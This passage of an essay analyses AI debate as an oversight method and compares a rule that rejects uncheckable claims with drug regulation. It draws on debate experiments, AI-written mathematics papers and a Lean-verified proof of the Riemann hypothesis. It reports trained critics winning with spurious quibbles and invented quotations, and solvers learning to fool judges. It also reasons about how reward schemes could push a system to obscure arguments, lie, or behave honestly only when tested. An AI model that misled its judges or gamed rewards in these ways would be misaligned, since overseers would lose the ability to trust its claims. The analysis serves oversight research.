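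The critic's behavior suggests that the debate rule may reject correct solutions. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but the instruction made no lasting difference because the critic earned points only when the judge voted against the solver.

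The quibbles seldom won a majority of the votes, but only because the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. The solver started out getting nearly two-thirds of the problems right, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct answers. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar experiment by another group in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

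Letting the solver reply may help. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference, but their critics had not been trained to win and had less practice at misleading judges.

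Two smaller experiments bear more directly on *u*. In one, the researchers trained the critic with the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The critic could evidently recognize more truths than it could convince the judge of, though the judge may have been hard to persuade or inconsistent. In the other experiment, the solver had to present its work in short numbered steps to make checking easier. Its accuracy peaked at a lower level than without the format and then fell faster. The researchers guessed that following the format had distracted the model from the mathematics.

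These results are more encouraging than Guan and Hou's failed attempt to train much smaller models in prover–estimator debate. But the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments voted on whether the final answer was right, and could vote for it without following the argument. The experiments did not test what would happen if the judge had to reject everything it couldn't check.

### Four hundred papers without a computer-checked proof

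In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. Around 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. A judge who accepted only papers with such code would have rejected about 400.

OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A month after the release, fewer than 1% of those 400 papers had turned out to be wrong, though more mistakes may come to light because checking hundreds of new results takes time. But the lack of Lean code is poor evidence that a result is false. Mathematicians have long accepted proofs that no computer has checked, and the post's author had the impression that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formal versions. If every paper except those three is correct, a rule requiring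 Lean code would have rejected 55% of the true results.

That 55% describes one release on one day, and OpenAI might have supplied many of the missing proofs given a few more months. Human experts can also check a paper without code, so *u* would be lower for a judge who could consult them.

Accepting every paper with code would also be a mistake. In about 38 of 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that the statement is the right one. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and the equation holds when all three numbers are zero.

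### Seventeen million lines in a day

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to read it, so a judge who had to follow the argument personally would have rejected it.

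The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had established four things:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proved that exact statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
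4. The proof was valid, according to several checking programs written by different people.

The last check mattered because Lean had recently had a bug of a kind that can make it accept a false proof. Two of the checking programs came with proofs that they could not accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that another independent program accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes.

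The certificate did not make the argument understandable. Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, is a working guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, it was 265 pages long and still relied on the Lean version for thirteen steps it did not prove. A mathematician with only the guide therefore lacked a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although one was available to anyone with Lean and a big enough computer.

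So *u* depends on the judge's tools as well as on the claim. It can also change quickly. A second version of the proof, posted on November 25, had only 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein soon confirmed it by checking it. The original proof is the kind of delicate argument that prover–estimator debate can reject but a computer can check in full.

Even in mathematics, however, some checks depend on people and equipment. The Riemann hypothesis was easy to state because Mathlib already had the definitions. The statement of another recent result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. When Anthropic asked the author to examine a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend a machine with 500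 gigabytes.

Outside mathematics and software, judges mostly lack such tools. A program can check the arithmetic in a medical study, but it can't prove that the researchers chose a sensible comparison group. Many of the claims people most need AI's help with are of this kind, and the mathematical examples are of little use for estimating *u* for them.

### Where the comparison with drugs holds

In both cases, the demand for proof burdens true claims as well as false ones. A company pays as much to test a good drug as a useless one. Kenton and colleagues' solver had to write out its steps whether its answer was right or wrong, and it ended up with fewer right answers.

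Deterrence is also hard to see in both cases, because a record of refusals leaves out the claims that nobody made. Peltzman had to forecast the number of drugs that companies would have introduced without the 1962 law, but AI researchers can train two copies of a model, one under the refusal rule and one without it, and compare their answers. This would directly measure how many true claims the rule deters, though only on questions with known answers.

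The difference between a slow review and a strict standard also applies to debate, at least partly. The FDA cut its approval times by hiring reviewers while still requiring proof that drugs worked. Lean users checked the Riemann proof in a day by sharing the work among many machines, without accepting a weaker proof. But in a debate, the time limit is often part of the standard. An argument that nobody can check in 45 seconds may be easy to check in an hour, so giving judges more time or faster tools can reduce *u*.

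### Where it may break down

A drug company with enough money can usually get more evidence by enrolling more patients, but some true claims may have no checkable argument, however much anyone spends. In the 2019 physics debates, for example, neither side could find the flaw in certain long arguments, and more money would not necessarily have helped. The refusal rule would be harsher than drug law for such claims, because the debater could do nothing to meet the standard.

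The closest medical counterpart is a disease with too few patients for a trial, for which the FDA has become willing to consider other kinds of evidence. A judge could similarly consider a system's record. If a system had made 200 predictions without explaining them and 190 had come true, its next unexplained prediction would deserve some trust. Under the refusal rule as it stands, the judge gives no credit for such a record. But the record could mislead, because a system, unlike a drug, could behave differently when it is being tested. It might be honest whenever it expected people to learn the answer and dishonest the rest of the time.

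A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a well-run trial, and the company can't improve those odds without cheating or changing the design. But a dishonest debater can keep looking for the argument most likely to fool a particular judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate as the solver learned the judge's weaknesses. True claims also face an opponent who gains when they are rejected, as the quibbling critic did. We therefore can't use the error rates of drug trials to estimate those of debate, where false acceptances and false rejections could both be more common.

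A company whose drug fails a trial may need years and millions of dollars to run another, while an AI system can try a new argument within minutes of a rejection. A true claim with a 70% chance of acceptance on each attempt would have a 97% chance of being accepted at least once in three independent attempts. Resubmission therefore makes many false rejections less serious, though it doesn't help a true claim that has no checkable argument. It also helps dishonest debaters, because a false claim with a 2.5% chance of fooling the judge each time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 independent attempts. A judge who allows resubmission would have to limit the number of attempts or raise the standard with each one.

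Finally, the harm from a mistake varies more from question to question than from drug to drug. The same AI system might suggest a cause for a minor software bug and certify the controls of a power station. The FDA deals with a narrower range, yet a single standard of proof still suits pancreatic cancer and prostate cancer badly.

### Should "unproven" be a third verdict?

The refusal rule would do less damage if people did not take a refusal to mean the claim was false. A judge could sort claims into accepted, refuted and unproven, and someone who needed an answer could look for other evidence about the unproven ones. Labeling a claim "unproven" might not be enough to protect it if it is true, though. After the Drug Efficacy Study, drugs could be taken off the market merely because they lacked good evidence.

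In training, the judge's verdict has to become a number. Suppose an accepted claim earns 1 point, a refuted claim 0 and an unproven claim *r*. If a system's checkable argument has probability *p* of surviving the debate, the system scores higher on average by making the argument uncheckable whenever *r* is greater than *p*. If *r* is half a point, it gains by obscuring every argument that has less than an even chance. The incentive is the same if an unproven claim earns nothing and a refuted one loses a point.

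The refusal rule avoids this problem by setting *r* to zero, but it can then reward lying. Suppose a system has found a true answer it can't prove, and also has a checkable argument for a false one that has a 2% chance of fooling the judge. The true answer earns nothing, while the false one earns 0.02 points on average. If *r* were 0.05, the true answer would earn more. A checkable argument with a 90% chance of success would also still earn more than an obscure one. A small credit for unproven claims could therefore work better than none, provided false arguments rarely fool the judge.

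The small credit also has a drawback, because a system that did not know the answer could earn the credit by making up an uncheckable claim. People would therefore have to treat every unproven claim with suspicion. There is little experimental evidence either way. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws and found that debate then did no better than training without a critic. But nearly every right answer to their math problems had a checkable argument, so allowing draws could do little to help.

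### Should the standard vary with the stakes?

Under the rule for weighing the two kinds of error, some uncheckable claims can be worth accepting. If half of all claims are true and *u* is 30%, an uncheckable claim has a 23% chance of being true. Accepting it is worthwhile if rejecting a true claim would do more than 3.3 times as much harm as accepting a false one. For example, a programmer who has run out of ideas loses a few minutes by trying a wrong explanation for a bug, but could save days by trying the right one. A 23% chance is too low, however, for a claim that a power station's controls are safe.

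Before each debate, someone would have to decide how much was at stake, and an AI system would have a reason to make the question look less important than it was. Small mistakes can also add up. A company that accepted thousands of unverified suggestions, each harmless on its own, could end up with software that nobody understood.

A system could also learn to mislead judges during training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver on only a fifth of their problems, its ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical ability did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while each math problem requires its own skills. If so, tricks learned on unimportant questions could also work on important ones.

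Elasky and colleagues also give a reason to be strict in training. They argue that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that bad reasoning works, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. This understates the harm of rejecting right answers, because a model that is never rewarded for a certain kind of true answer will learn to give some other answer instead. Even so, it seems safer to keep one strict standard for training and let the standard for using answers vary. The programmer with the bug could then try an unproven suggestion without the system earning any extra reward for it.
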